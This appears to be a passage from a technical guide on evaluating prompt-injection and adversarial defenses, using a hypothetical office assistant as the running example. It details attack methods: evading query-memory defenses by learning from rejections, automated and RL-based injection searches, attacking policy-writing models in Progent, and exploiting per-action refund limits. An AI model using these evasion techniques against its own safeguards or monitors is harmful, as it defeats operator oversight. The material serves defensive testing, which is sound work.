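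Too few draws leave the gradient noisy. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so 150 draws give about a quarter of the error of 10. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), attackers typically used around 10 to 30 draws, while the paper's defense needed about 150 for a stable estimate of how it would classify a picture.

Attackers can also reduce gradient noise without taking more draws. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a random-transformation defense to be as robust as possible, using only smooth transformations so that the gradients were exact. Ordinary EOT reduced its accuracy from 89% to 71%, and an improved attack reduced it to 6%. The improved attack averaged the network's raw scores before calculating the objective, which made the gradient less noisy, and used earlier steps to smooth each new one. It needed over a thousand steps to level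 off. On CIFAR-10, the same improvements lowered accuracy only from 34% to 30%.

The success criterion should also account for repeated attempts when a stage is random, because an attacker can send the same e-mail again. If the stage lets an e-mail through with probability p on each independent attempt, an attacker who sends it k times gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An e-mail that passes 10% of the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, so the 10% rate per attempt would badly understate the risk to the office assistant.

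### Working from yes-or-no answers

An attacker who sees only the final decision can still search for adversarial images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with a heavily altered image that the classifier misclassifies. The attack then reduces the alteration while keeping the label wrong.

A later attack, HopSkipJump, extracts a direction from the same kind of answer. The attacker first finds a picture x at the boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label, then tries B small random moves u₁ to u_B:

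direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + αu_b) · u_b

Here α is the size of the moves, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong after the move and −1 if it is correct. Suppose the attacker tries moving up, down, left and right, and the label is wrong only after moving up or right. Adding those two moves and subtracting the others gives a direction diagonally up and to the right. The attacker can therefore get a direction from a hard threshold, but only near the boundary and only after many queries.

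Many of those queries are useless if the pipeline changes the input first. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that ordinary preprocessing could make such attacks up to seven times less effective. For example, a system that shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels on each side to 224 by discarding pixels keeps fewer than 5% of them. An attacker who doesn't know this spends most of their effort on pixels that never reach the classifier.

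The remedy depends on the step. For resizing, the attacker searches among small pictures, which the resizing step leaves alone, and then calculates the large picture that shrinks to the result. For compression, the attacker favours changes that survive it. The table gives the average distance HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong label:

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
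|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Shrinking by discarding pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking by blending pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

More queries didn't let the unaware attack catch up. In two cases that Sitawarin and colleagues followed over time, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries. But knowing the preprocessing didn't always restore the attack's full strength, as the last row shows. In a harder test, where the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, the distance was 19.1 with no preprocessing. A chain of resizing, cropping and JPEG compression raised it to 283.1 for an attacker who didn't know the chain, and to 153.7 for one who did.

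An attacker can discover the preprocessing by guessing and checking. They find two almost identical pictures with different labels, so that a slight disturbance is likely to change at least one of the labels, then alter both pictures in a way that the guessed preprocessing would erase. If neither label changes after enough trials, the guess is probably right. On public models, this took an average of 632 queries for an arbitrary resizing step and about 49 when the attacker tried only common settings. The attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues built on *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, which had found most defenses against manipulated scaling ineffective once the attack also took the classifier into account.

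The office assistant's rule layer might work like the design described earlier, which makes the case uniform, removes stray characters and corrects typos. If so, an automated search that varied only capitalization and spelling would repeatedly test the classifier on the same cleaned text. The testers should first clean each candidate in the same way, discard duplicates and use their 500 e-mails per goal on texts that still differ.

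### Defenses that remember past queries

Attackers who search by trial and error send many similar inputs, so some defenses look for that similarity. Blacklight stores fingerprints of recent pictures from all users and rejects a new picture that is too close to an earlier one. Its designers reported that a wide range of attacks had a 0% success rate against it, including some that randomly rotated and shifted each picture to disguise the search.

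*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the defense's rejections as a search signal. The attack tries changes of different sizes and uses binary search to find the smallest size that the defense usually accepts. It then searches with changes of that size and replaces each rejected query with another random one. Earlier attempts to disguise queries with random changes had mostly failed because the changes disrupted the search as much as they hid it.

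The new method raised one standard attack's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 99%. That attack needed an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 for an undefended model. At the prices of commercial image services, the additional queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per picture. On ImageNet, the improved HopSkipJump attack reached only 50% against Blacklight, while the best attack reached 100%. A tester who adapted only HopSkipJump would therefore have overrated the defense.

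Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold increased its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight was combined with a second defense of the same kind, the best reported attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Another defense banned accounts, but each attack needed between 2 and 21 accounts. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues argue in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that defenses that detect attacks by similarity face a fundamental trade-off.

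Newer versions again came with claims of 100% robustness. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses in several of them. One attack replaces the picture's border during the search so that successive queries look different, then restores it at the end. Randomly cropping and resizing the input lowered attack success by up to 26.5%, so combining defenses may still be worthwhile.

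For the office assistant, a memory of past e-mails would have to distinguish an attacker's drafts from the many nearly identical messages from customers asking where their order is. The company would need to measure how often the memory causes false refusals on real mail, and test it against an attacker who learns from its rejections how much rewording is enough to evade it.

### The search loop for text

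Gradient attacks work less reliably on text than on images because text consists of discrete tokens, and a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore describe attacks on language models more generally, as a loop of four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the promising ones, and update the search.

| Form | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
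|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Use gradients to suggest replacement tokens | Probability of the answer the attacker wants | Keep the best replacements | Edit the text |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes candidates | Reward based on the target's behavior | Favour candidates with high rewards | Adjust the attacker model's weights |
| Evolutionary | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | A number and written comments from a critic model | Keep a pool of promising candidates | Choose which ones to rewrite next |
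| Human | People write or edit candidates | Observe the target and the result | Keep what worked | Change strategy |

The gradient form can take a huge number of queries. Nasr and colleagues cite a common setting for one such attack that uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimize 20 tokens. They generally recommend the other three forms.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model had five tries per session and received the target's response and a score after each one. It ran 32 sessions for each test case, and its weights were updated based on which sessions went best. The evolutionary attack kept a database of promising texts to show the model that wrote the next ones, and did not change that model's weights.

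Participants in the public competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. Together, the participants beat every case in a selected set of test cases, while the evolutionary search beat 69%. The search alone would therefore have missed almost a third of the vulnerable cases. However, this compares hundreds of people with one program, so a typical tester might not do better than the program.

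### When every answer is "blocked"

All these loops need candidates with different scores. If a pipeline blocks every candidate and gives no other information, an evolutionary search has no basis for keeping one over another.

The problem is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a model to attack defenses against prompt injection, gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker model writes a group of K texts, and the training method compares each reward rᵢ with the group's average:

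advantage of text i ∝ rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K)/K

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely. If all the rewards are 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Suppose one text in 1,000 succeeds and each group has 32 texts. The chance that a group contains no success is 0.999³², or about 97%, so nearly all the computing time is wasted.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and far less when the answer is nearly always the same. If a stage blocks 99% of candidates, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. An evaluator has three general ways to get more information.

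The simplest approach is to expose the internal scores in a test build of the pipeline. Suppose four versions of an e-mail score 0.97, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.43 on the office assistant's input classifier, which blocks at 0.40. A tester who sees the scores can tell that the attack is improving and that a fifth version may pass, whereas an outsider sees only that all four were blocked. Testers should also log which rule matched and what the model would have answered if the filters hadn't blocked the e-mail. More detail can hinder a search, as it did in *AutoDojo*, so testers should run the search both with and without the scores and keep any attack that works.

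If the stage belongs to a supplier who won't reveal its scores, the evaluator can train a substitute. They send the supplier's service a varied set of texts, record which ones it blocks, and train a local classifier to predict those decisions. They then search using the substitute's scores and gradients, and check the best candidates on the real service. The main danger is that the search finds texts that fool only the substitute. A substitute that agrees with the service on 98% of ordinary mail may still be wrong about most of the strange texts that a search produces. The evaluator should therefore measure agreement on those texts, add the disagreements to the training data, and retrain the substitute.

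The evaluator can also start with an easier problem. The company might first search with the input threshold at 0.90, then lower it in stages to 0.40, starting each search from the previous successes. It could also use fewer filters or a smaller refund at first. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) applies this idea to the choice of target, training its attacker model on a sequence of targets. The model already had ways to explore and to learn from rare successes, but these didn't guarantee a first success within a limited number of queries. The sequence was meant to provide that initial signal. The evaluator still has to run the final search against the real pipeline, because an attack that beats a lenient filter may have no successful version against a strict one.

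*Learning to Inject* (2026) gets a signal from failed attempts instead. A separate model compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. The estimated probability becomes part of the reward, so the attacker model can learn before any attack succeeds. This feedback depends on how accurate the estimates are, and a text can seem increasingly persuasive without getting closer to passing a particular filter.

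### Whether the extra information is unfair

Testers should have more information than outsiders do. Giving them the classifier's scores is fair to the defense, even though no customer can read them, because the scores don't change which e-mails the pipeline admits. They only help the testers find those e-mails in 20 working days, while real attackers may have years. *Obfuscated Gradients* makes a similar point about computing time. A defense that takes ten seconds to attack isn't more robust than one that takes one second just because the attack is slower.

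To keep the test fair, the company should confirm every attack on the ordinary pipeline, with the scores hidden. An e-mail that works there would also work for an outsider who happened to write it. The test build must match the ordinary one in everything except logging, or the testers may spend their time looking for vulnerabilities in a system that nobody uses.

The objection is stronger when the defense is meant to interrupt the search itself. Blacklight's designers claimed that it stops attackers who have to query the protected model. Building the attack entirely on a private copy with the memory switched off does not test that claim. If the company relies on limiting attempts or banning senders, it also needs a test in which the attacker has only an outsider's information and those measures apply from the first e-mail.

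## Testing hand-written rules and permission checks

Anyone with the code can read whether the office assistant's permission check allows a $250 refund on a $180 order, so searching with 500 e-mails is a poor way to find out. Hand-written rules are deterministic, so a tester can list the cases a rule distinguishes, run all of them, and sometimes prove that it never allows a certain result. But a rule can work exactly as written and still fail to prevent the harm it was written for, and the tester's main job is to find such failures.

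The gap depends on whether the defense examines text, as the rule layer does, or proposed actions, as the permission check does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that blocking malicious text treats only the symptom of prompt injection. Defenders should also ask what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use, and whether that authority is limited.

### Rules that look for bad text

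Testers should attack a blocklist with new wordings, as they would any other filter. Checking the model's output with a rule is easier when the company knows exactly which secrets it wants to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested such a rule. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an attacker model rewrote its attacks for up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each.

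Four of the defenses relied on the model to follow security instructions. A fifth screened the user's messages with text patterns and a classifier. All five failed within 277 rounds, and the message screen failed first, at round 39. The output filter, which runs in ordinary application code, let no leaks through, alone or combined with the other five. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

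The filter blocks any response that contains a piece of the system prompt. The grader counts a leak if the response contains a secret's exact characters (ignoring case), the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. Both check for copied text, so they would miss a secret spelled backwards. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that rewording and encoding can evade both, so their count of zero leaks covers only verbatim copies. They also saw attacks that extracted information from changes in the model's refusals, without the secret appearing in any response.

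The shared blind spot also affected the search. The attacker model built on the highest-scoring attacks, and an encoded leak would have scored zero, so the search was unlikely to develop attacks of that kind.

Deep and colleagues also removed the filter from the combined defense. This let 23 of 5,000 attacks score above zero, but the highest score was 0.10, and leaking a single secret scores 0.30. No secret leaked verbatim even then, so this ablation doesn't show that the filter protected any. The better evidence for the filter is that it stopped every verbatim copy when used alone, whereas the undefended model revealed its whole prompt within ten rounds. The study did not measure how many legitimate responses the filter would block. Swept AI, the company behind most of the work, sells this kind of testing.

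A better test would use a grader that also looks for the secrets in reworded and encoded forms. The company can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the model receives. If the order database returns only the sender's own orders, the model has no other customer's record to encode.

### Checks that limit actions

In security engineering, a reference monitor is code that examines every attempted action. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply three requirements that J. P. Anderson set out in 1972: the monitor must run every time, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify. They pair the monitor with the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires.

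The office assistant's check on refunds is a small reference monitor. It allows a refund of amount a on order o to recipient r if

r = customer(o) and a ≤ price(o)

and it sends refunds above $200 to the reviewer. Suppose an order can have four statuses. The recipient either matches or doesn't, and the amount can be below, equal to or above both the price and the $200 threshold. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, and the company can test them all in seconds. It can't do anything similar for the wordings of an e-mail.

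A full test of such a check has five steps:

1. Write down the outcomes that must never happen, in terms of money, goods and data.
2. Find every route to each outcome and confirm that it passes through the check.
3. Rewrite each forbidden action in every form that the tool would treat as the same action.
4. Attack whatever the check relies on, such as labels on data, rules written by a model, and human approvals.
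5. Look for harm that the check permits.

Most tests of hand-written rules and permission checks don't require the language model, because a script can propose the forbidden actions directly, as if the attacker had complete control of the model.

The outcomes should describe the harm, not how the check works. For refunds, the company might write that money goes only to the customer who paid, that total refunds on an order never exceed its price, that no customer receives more than $200 a month without a person's approval, and that nobody gets money back for goods they received and kept.

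The refund tool is only one route to these outcomes. The assistant may also be able to issue store credit, send a replacement or pay a supplier's invoice, and an old program that retries failed payments may skip the check. Testers can compare the payment provider's log with the check's log, since every payment should have a matching approval. Missing rules increased harm in a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues in which the attacker controlled the model. Average harm on a ten-point scale rose from 0.69 with all the rules in place to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent.

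### Variants with the same meaning

A check can block an action in one form and allow it in another. The payment tool might accept an amount as a number or as text, in dollars or in cents. If the check reads "25000" as dollars and the tool reads it as cents, the check tests a $25,000 refund when the tool would issue $250. A negative amount would also pass the test a ≤ price(o), and its effect would depend on the payment provider.

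Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four checks of increasing strictness and tested them on 33 variants of attacks that would do real damage if let through. Some variants replaced one recipient with a list, and others used an address that resembled an approved one. The table also gives success rates for a simulated attacker who tries different variants in up to 25 attempts, and for fixed attacks on an agent running a real model, Qwen2.5-7B.

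| Check | Variants allowed (of 33) | Attacker who tries variants | Fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 85% | 67% |
| Basic checks on arguments | 18 | 85% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 | 31% | 22% |
| Checks tied to the user's task | 1 | 8% | 8% |

The basic and hardened checks looked equally good against the fixed attacks, but the basic one allowed three times as many variants. A company that ran only the fixed attacks could deploy the weaker check. The usual remedy is to convert every proposed action to one standard form, check that form, and pass exactly the same form to the tool.

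### How CaMeL and Progent work

For a general-purpose agent, nobody can write a separate rule for every request in advance. CaMeL and Progent address this in different ways.

CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, hand-written policies check those labels. If an employee asks the assistant to tell Dana when her order will arrive, the program might find Dana's latest e-mail, extract an order number, look up the delivery date and send it to Dana. A command hidden in the e-mail can't add a step to this program.

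It can still supply a false value. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish control flow (which steps run, and in what order) from data flow (the values those steps use). The two-model design protects only control flow. They built a version for agents that operate a computer, and used a fake cookie notice to send an agent to an attacker's website through a branch already in its plan. Their version had no data policies, because a click at some point on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. In Dana's case, by contrast, a policy could check that the order belongs to Dana.

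According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a completion rate of 67%. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels that leak information despite its policies.

Progent works with an existing agent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy as a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as allowing messages only to one recipient. Ordinary code compares every proposed call with the list and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

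A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks the condition for all possible arguments. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed it.

The proof guarantees only that permissions never grow without approval, so the model's first policy can still be wrong. If that policy allows payments to anyone, every later policy can satisfy the condition and the attacker can still get paid.

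Shi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% on another benchmark, ASB, without Progent. Progent lowered these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to represent a careless user. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and 0% when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

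Both systems lose much of their usefulness when the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all do. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of them with any model in that study. In their own tests on AgentDyn, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for large sets of tools. The office assistant mostly handles tasks of this kind, so it would have a similar problem.

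### Attacking what the check relies on

A source label is only as reliable as the process that assigns it. If an employee forwards a customer's e-mail, the assistant may label the whole text as coming from staff. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a publicly documented case in which a user accepted an add-on as a trusted resource for an agent, and the add-on contained a hidden malicious instruction. Testers can place marked text in every source the assistant reads, including attachments, forwarded messages and the notes field of an order, and record which label each piece of text receives.

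Human approval can fail when requests are repeated. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer, with no permission check behind them, handling requests from a model the attacker controlled. Even a reviewer who never tired and missed only 10% of bad requests let through a severe action in 92.6% of episodes, because the model could keep submitting requests. For a reviewer who did tire, the rate was 100%. Refusing everything after the first request in an episode lowered the rate to 17.3% but also stopped the agent from completing about 4% of legitimate tasks.

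Progent relies on a policy written by a model that reads untrusted material, so an attacker can try to get that model to allow the wrong call. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, which raised the success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested the same idea with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized. The table gives averages over three runs.

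| AgentDojo suite | No Progent, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops the standard attack. The 2.6% is only weak evidence that it withstands an adaptive one, because the adaptive attack was a single hand-written template, with no search to improve it when it failed. It also did worse than the standard attack on the Slack tasks, probably because the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test it by running the new text against the undefended agent. An attacker who could choose the better text for each suite would have averaged at least 4.8%.

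The workspace suite adds nothing to the comparison because no attack worked there even without Progent. Each suite also had only eight user tasks. Some of Progent's apparent security may come from the agent doing less, since the share of user tasks it completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Both groups let expansions of the policy take effect. This makes the test harder for Progent, but it also means the low rates depend partly on the policy writer's judgement, which a better attack might defeat. A company can remove that opening by denying all expansions, but its agent will fail at more tasks.

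Ma and colleagues later ran a broader test across five models. Their automated search succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of cases against Progent and 0% to 1.8% against CaMeL, though agents using CaMeL completed only 26% to 53% of tasks when nobody attacked. The search raised the success rate against Progent on some models, for example from 2.8% to 4.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On that model, the user left the choice of action to outside text in 24 cases, too few for a reliable rate. The search succeeded in five of them and the standard attack in one.

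These results are much better than those of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. But the attacker in *AutoDojo* didn't know which defense was in place, and the search for attacks ran against a different policy-writing model from the one in the final test. Neither study tried an attacker who reads the policy and looks for harm it allows. Narisetty and colleagues name that as the next experiment.

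### Harm within permitted actions

Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. They left two of the attack goals in AgentDojo's travel suite out of their tests because those goals only steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, which no rule about permitted bookings would block. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, every successful attack on CaMeL came from the travel suite, and goals of this kind may account for some of them.

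The harm can be more serious than a worse hotel booking. In one of their banking cases, an attacker had changed the account number on a bill that a user asked the agent to pay, so the agent made an ordinary payment to the wrong person. *The Devil is in the Context* describes a similar attack through a public issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which the malicious steps were part of the issue-fixing work the user had authorized. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the strictest check blocked every severe action, but a model under the attacker's control could still write a false report or put a phishing link in a permitted e-mail. They conclude that more checking of arguments can't remove this remaining risk.

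Some of it comes from rules that look at one action at a time. The office assistant's check limits each refund to the price of the order. On a $150 order it would allow ten refunds of $150, or $1,500 in all, and the reviewer would see none of them because each is below $200. A tester can find this without sending an e-mail, by comparing the rule with the outcome the company wrote down. If p is the price and a₁ to aₙ are the refunds on one order,

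the rule ensures: aᵢ ≤ p for each refund

the company needs: a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ p

The rule guarantees only that the total is at most n × p, and nothing limits n.

To fix this, the check needs the running total S of earlier refunds on the order. It should allow a new refund only if a > 0 and S + a ≤ p. The total can then never exceed the price, because S starts at zero and each permitted refund leaves the new total at or below p. This proof assumes that no other route pays refunds, that both amounts are in the same currency, and that S is updated before the next check. Each assumption needs a test. For example, if two requests are sent at the same instant, the check might read S = 0 for both and allow both.

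Progent's rule language can't express this limit directly, because its conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call. The refund tool itself would have to keep the total.

Even the corrected rule allows someone to split a $900 refund into five payments of $180 and avoid the reviewer. The company can keep adding limits, and each one changes what an attacker can still obtain:

| Limit in the check | What an attacker can still get without review |
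|---|---|
| Each refund at most the price | Any amount, through repeated refunds |
| Total per order at most the price | The full price of any order, in parts of up to $200 |
| Also at most $200 per customer in a month | $200 a month for each account |
| Also at most $3,000 a month for the whole company | $3,000 a month |

None of these limits detects a customer who keeps the goods and says they never arrived. The company could require proof of return before it pays, but customers whose parcels really were lost couldn't provide it, so the check can only limit the loss from this kind of fraud. An attacker with 50 accounts, each with a suitable order, could take $10,000 a month under the third limit and $3,000 under the fourth. The company can calculate those figures without estimating how often an attack succeeds. The drawback is that more honest customers will have to wait for the reviewer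 in a busy month.

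## Deciding whether a failed attack is evidence of strength

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection and then tested them against attacks. They trained a copy of each model to respond to material containing an injection as the original would respond to the same material without it. This reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, from 39.5% to 1.0%. For an adaptive test, they used PISmith, which trains an attacker model on its own successes. With most combinations of model and defense, the attacker never earned a reward.

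In these runs, the attack had no reward to learn from, so it never adapted. Dhouib and colleagues left the runs out of their results instead of reporting an adaptive attack success rate of 0%. They wrote that a failed optimization run is not evidence of robustness, and they limited their claims to attacks chosen without regard to the model. The runs suggest that the attacker model's first attempts rarely worked, but a fixed set of unfamiliar texts would have given the same information.

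They don't report whether the attack also got no reward against the undefended models. If it got none against undefended Gemma, the attack was clearly at fault, because fixed texts beat that model 39.5% of the time.

### How much a failure should change anyone's mind

A failed search is informative only if the search would probably have succeeded against a weak pipeline. Let w be the probability, judged before the test, that a working attack exists, and let d be the chance that the search finds one if it does. After a failed search,

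probability that a working attack exists = w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

Given the record of broken defenses, the company might start with a probability of w = 0.8 that its defense has a weakness. If its search finds existing weaknesses 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that probability to 29%. If the search finds them only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 78%, and the company has learned almost nothing from 20 days of testing. The detection rate d is close to zero for a search that never receives a signal.

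Nobody knows d for a new pipeline, but testers can estimate it by running the search on pipelines that they know to be weak.

### Testing the attack before trusting it

Carlini and colleagues recommend several tests of the attack itself in their 2019 checklist for image defenses. Four of these tests suit pipelines well because the right outcome is known in advance.

| Expected result | Test on the office assistant | What a different result suggests |
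|---|---|---|
| The attack works on the undefended model | Switch off every added stage and run the same search | The attack is weak, or the goals are impossible |
| Success rises with budget, then levels off | Compare 125, 250 and 500 e-mails per goal | The search is stuck, or it stopped too early |
| More access never hurts | Run the search with the classifiers' scores shown and hidden | The search uses the scores badly |
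| The search finds a weakness planted on purpose | Have a colleague secretly weaken a copy of the pipeline | The search misses weaknesses of that kind |

An attack may fail because its goal was impossible in the test, which is easy to overlook. Dhouib and colleagues made sure the agent always had the tool an attack needed, so that no attack failed merely because the action was unavailable. Nasr and colleagues excluded the goals of stealing certain secrets because one filter mistook those secrets for attacks and removed them. Every refund attack on the office assistant would fail if the test account had no order to refund.

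For attacks on images, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to remove the limit on how much the image can be changed, since an unlimited attack should always succeed. Testers of the office assistant can do the equivalent by switching off all the checks and writing the model's instructions themselves. If the assistant still doesn't pay the refund, something is wrong with the test. Carlini and colleagues also advise removing only the parts meant for security and leaving the other processing steps in place. If the assistant still seems robust with only its typo correction running, that step is probably garbling the attack.

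Their rule of thumb for budget is to double the number of search steps and check that success doesn't increase. They point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The search's objective can also show that it stopped too early. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for prompts that made the model likely to begin a compliant answer. The log-probability of that beginning, which can't exceed 0, reached a median of −0.001 on undefended Vicuna but only −1.339 on undefended Llama-2, so the Llama-2 search still had plenty of room to improve.

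The search succeeded on 15% of requests against undefended Llama-2 and on 50% when the model had the stage that votes over altered copies of the prompt. To check whether the defense had made the model weaker, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the undefended model the prompts from one run against the defended model. Those prompts worked on 42% of requests, so most of the apparent harm from the defense was due to the search failing to find good attacks on the undefended model.

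Testers should compare attacks with different levels of access on each goal separately, because attacks with similar average success rates can succeed on different goals. If an attacker who sees only final results achieves a goal that the fully informed attacker missed, the informed attacker's search needs to be improved. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying random changes, which should do worse than any directed search.

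Planted weaknesses give the most direct estimate of d. Someone outside the test team could make ten copies of the office assistant, each with one flaw, such as an input classifier that reads only the start of a long message. If the testers find nine of the ten, d is about 0.9 for flaws like these, though with so few trials it could be from about 0.55 to almost 1. Natural weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones.

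Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defenses would pass every test on their checklist, and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not meet every item. A failed test is a good reason to repair the attack, but passing every test rules out only the mistakes the tests can detect.

### Success by number of attempts

An attack that succeeds 0.3% of the time may sound harmless. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, though, 1,000 independent ones succeed at least once with probability

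1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This formula assumes that every goal is equally hard and that the attacker learns nothing. Suppose instead that only some goals are achievable. The three pipelines below have the same success rate for a single attempt:

| Achievable goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, at 0.3% per attempt | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
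| One in 10, at 3% per attempt | 0.3% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 10% |
| One in 100, at 30% per attempt | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Real goals differ in difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that the choice of harmful request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded on Vicuna, and about half on Llama-2.

Learning has the opposite effect, since later attempts can be much better than early ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, a defense that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key. Their attacker model started with simple texts, which all scored poorly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into a successful attack. A tester who stopped while the scores were still low would have overrated the defense, and no formula based on the early attempts would have predicted the jump. Against other defenses, the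 scores rose gradually.

The only reliable approach is to measure how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 71% of cases against GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, with a limit of 800 attempts per case. The median successful case took 110 attempts, so a tester who had stopped at 110 would have reported a success rate of about 36%.

Most of their searches levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. But they ran only one search per case, and they expect that several parallel runs would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini. The levelling off may only mean that a single run had stopped producing new ideas.

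### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues used both a public competition and an automated search to attack 29 scenarios, most of which paired a defense with a model. The competition's participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the people, because hundreds could try each scenario (though usually fewer than 500 did), while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one tester shouldn't expect the competition's 100% success rate. But the people broke scenarios that the search missed, so a person might succeed where an automated search fails.

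The competition also produced success rates per submission, which are easy to misread. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it, but participants still beat that challenge. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The mix of submissions probably differed, since some participants were inexperienced or may have sent many automated entries, while others kept shortening successful texts to earn more points. A company that runs a similar contest should report the share of goals that at least one participant achieved, the number of participants, and the hours they spent.

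### Attacks built by AI agents

AI agents could eventually give every tester something closer to a crowd of experts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave each agent the paper and code for an image defense and asked it to write a program that generates images that fool the defense. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers, and 24 simplified defenses from a training course.

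For the agent with the 75% and 13% success rates, the exercise score was almost six times too high, and the company could make a similar overestimate if it relied on weaknesses planted in tidy code. Adding the published attack paper to an agent's instructions did not significantly improve its success, so the agents seem to have had more trouble carrying out attacks than thinking of them.

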